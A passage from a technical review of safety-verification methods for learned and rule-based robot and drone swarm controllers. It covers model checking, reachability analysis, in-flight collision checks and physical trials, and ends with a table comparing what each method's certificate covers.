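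The certificate covers the final machine, not the retrained network, so engineers would have to run the machine to benefit from it. The loop may also end without meeting the requirement. All the tests used a single robot, and with a team of robots the finite model would quickly become too large.

### Checking the network itself

If the model of the world is finite, engineers can check a memoryless network without extracting anything. They run the network on each possible starting state to get its action, then work out which states can follow. They repeat this with every new state until no more appear, then give the resulting states and transitions to a model checker. COOL-MC, described earlier, works this way.

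The network supplies every action, so there is no extraction error. Its size and type hardly matter, because the method uses only its inputs and outputs. For the single wheeled robot with 1,200 possible states, the method runs the network at most 1,200 times.

Recurrent networks are harder to check directly. The hidden state becomes part of the system's state, and its values may never repeat exactly, so the search may not end. An extracted state machine avoids this problem because it has a finite number of memory states, but the certificate then applies to the machine, not the network.

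Farooq and Iqbal used trees because of the restriction to one agent, which may come more from the software than from the amount of computation. By their figure, a pair of drones has about 160,000 states, so running both networks in every state would take only 320,000 network evaluations. Running the networks directly would remove the mismatch between trees and networks if the model tracked everything that the networks receive as input. The model would still use statistical stand-ins for the other drones, and a joint model of all five would still be far too large.

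Real robots move continuously, so a complete check has to cover infinitely many states. Reachability analysis can do this, but the sets of states it computes are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow at each step until the sets include unsafe states that the robot would never reach.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, most successful demonstrations involve small simulated systems, such as a single quadrotor or a simplified car. Many tools also handle only fairly shallow networks without memory, while modern robot controllers are often much more complex. For teams of robots, one proposal is to give each robot a contract stating what it guarantees as long as the others keep theirs. Engineers could then check the robots one at a time, but nobody has yet applied this to learned controllers at a practical scale.

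Even a swarm with simple handwritten rules can be difficult to check. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that synchronise their flashes. Each robot has a clock and flashes when the clock reaches 1, and every flash moves the other robots' clocks forward. When every clock started at a known value, proving that 280 robots synchronise took just under four minutes. When the starting values could vary by even a hundredth of a cycle, the proof succeeded for two robots but could not be completed for three within a minute. Small differences in the starting values change the order of the flashes, and the analysis has to follow each possible order separately.

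### Checking a swarm during flight

Drones in a swarm can check their own motion as they fly, without a proof in advance that the swarm is safe. Phillips, Tran and Bradley tested this outdoors with eight quadrotors in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026). Every half second, each drone calculates a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds. It broadcasts the box by radio and compares it with the boxes it receives from the others. If its box overlaps another, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station signals it to continue.

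To test the system, the researchers sent the drones to the same point in the air. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2 percent.

Radio communication was the weak point. The drones received only about 60 percent of the expected messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate a 99 percent chance that at least one of five consecutive messages arrives, but this assumes that the losses are independent. Delays also reduce the warning time. In the second round of flights, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, which used up most of the four-second window.

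The researchers estimate that each drone's computer could handle 3,968 drones, although the timings from their second round of flights give a limit of about 630. They expect the radio network to fail long before that.

The check does not analyze the controller, so it would work the same way with a neural network. However, it covers only the next few seconds and relies on a simple model of motion. It is also unsuited to dense swarms. The boxes allow for a GPS error of 1.5 m in every direction, so two drones less than 3 m apart along each axis would trigger the brake even while hovering, and a crowd of drones could get stuck while avoiding a collision.

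### Simulation and physical trials

A proof about a model cannot show that the real world behaves like the model, but physical trials can reveal differences. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom and must keep out of a zone in front of the fire exit. The robots followed handwritten rules that included random movement. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

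The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the physical trials. Although the detailed simulator and the real robots ran the same code, the real robots spent much more time in and around the forbidden zone.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
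| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

With so few trials, chance may explain part of the gap. The researchers also used a model checker, but they built its model from averaged simulation data, so it could not reveal problems that did not appear in the simulations.

A few physical trials are enough to expose a frequent fault, but they can't show that a fault is rare. If all five trials had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 45 percent. Simulation allows far more runs, but its results apply only to the simulated world.

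### Which controller needs approval

Official guidance focuses on the system in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. Developers have to evaluate the inference model too, and check that the conversion has not harmed its performance. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of the complete weapon system, and new tests if the system changes later, for example through machine learning.

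If the robot runs the network, a proof about the extracted tree could support an application for approval, but it probably could not replace evidence about the network itself. If engineers run the tree instead, the proof applies to the controller that needs approval. If they keep the network and add a fallback controller, they need evidence about the network, the fallback and the switch between them as one system.

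### The methods compared

| Method | What the certificate covers | What engineers still have to assume | Largest team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer a certificate from the surrogate | The surrogate | The network behaves like the surrogate, and the world behaves like the model | 7 simulated drones, checked in pairs |
| Run the surrogate | The controller in use | The world behaves like the model, and the robot can sense every input | The same 7 drones, but only in the model checker |
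| Add an extracted fallback (Zhu and colleagues) | The network and fallback together | The equations of motion are right, disturbances stay within limits, and the whole state is known | 8 simulated cars |
| Add a separately designed fallback (Xiong and Jagannathan) | The network and fallback together, for a limited number of steps | Motion is close to linear, and disturbances stay within limits | 8 simulated cars that interact |
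| Extract, check and retrain (Carr and colleagues) | The final state machine | The finite model of the task is right | 1 simulated robot |
| Model-check the states that the network reaches | The network | The finite model of the world is right | 1 agent |
| Analyse the network's reachable states | The network | The equations of motion are right | Mostly single simulated robots |
| Analyse a swarm with handwritten rules (Schupp and colleagues) | The rules, in a model of the swarm | The model matches the real robots | 280 robots from fixed starting values, 2 from a range |
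| Check for collisions in flight (Phillips and colleagues) | The next 4 seconds of motion | Enough messages arrive in time, the motion model is right, and braking is safe | 8 real drones |
| Run simulations and physical trials (Abeywickrama and colleagues) | Nothing, but the trials give an estimate of how often failures occur | The test conditions resemble real use | 5 real robots |
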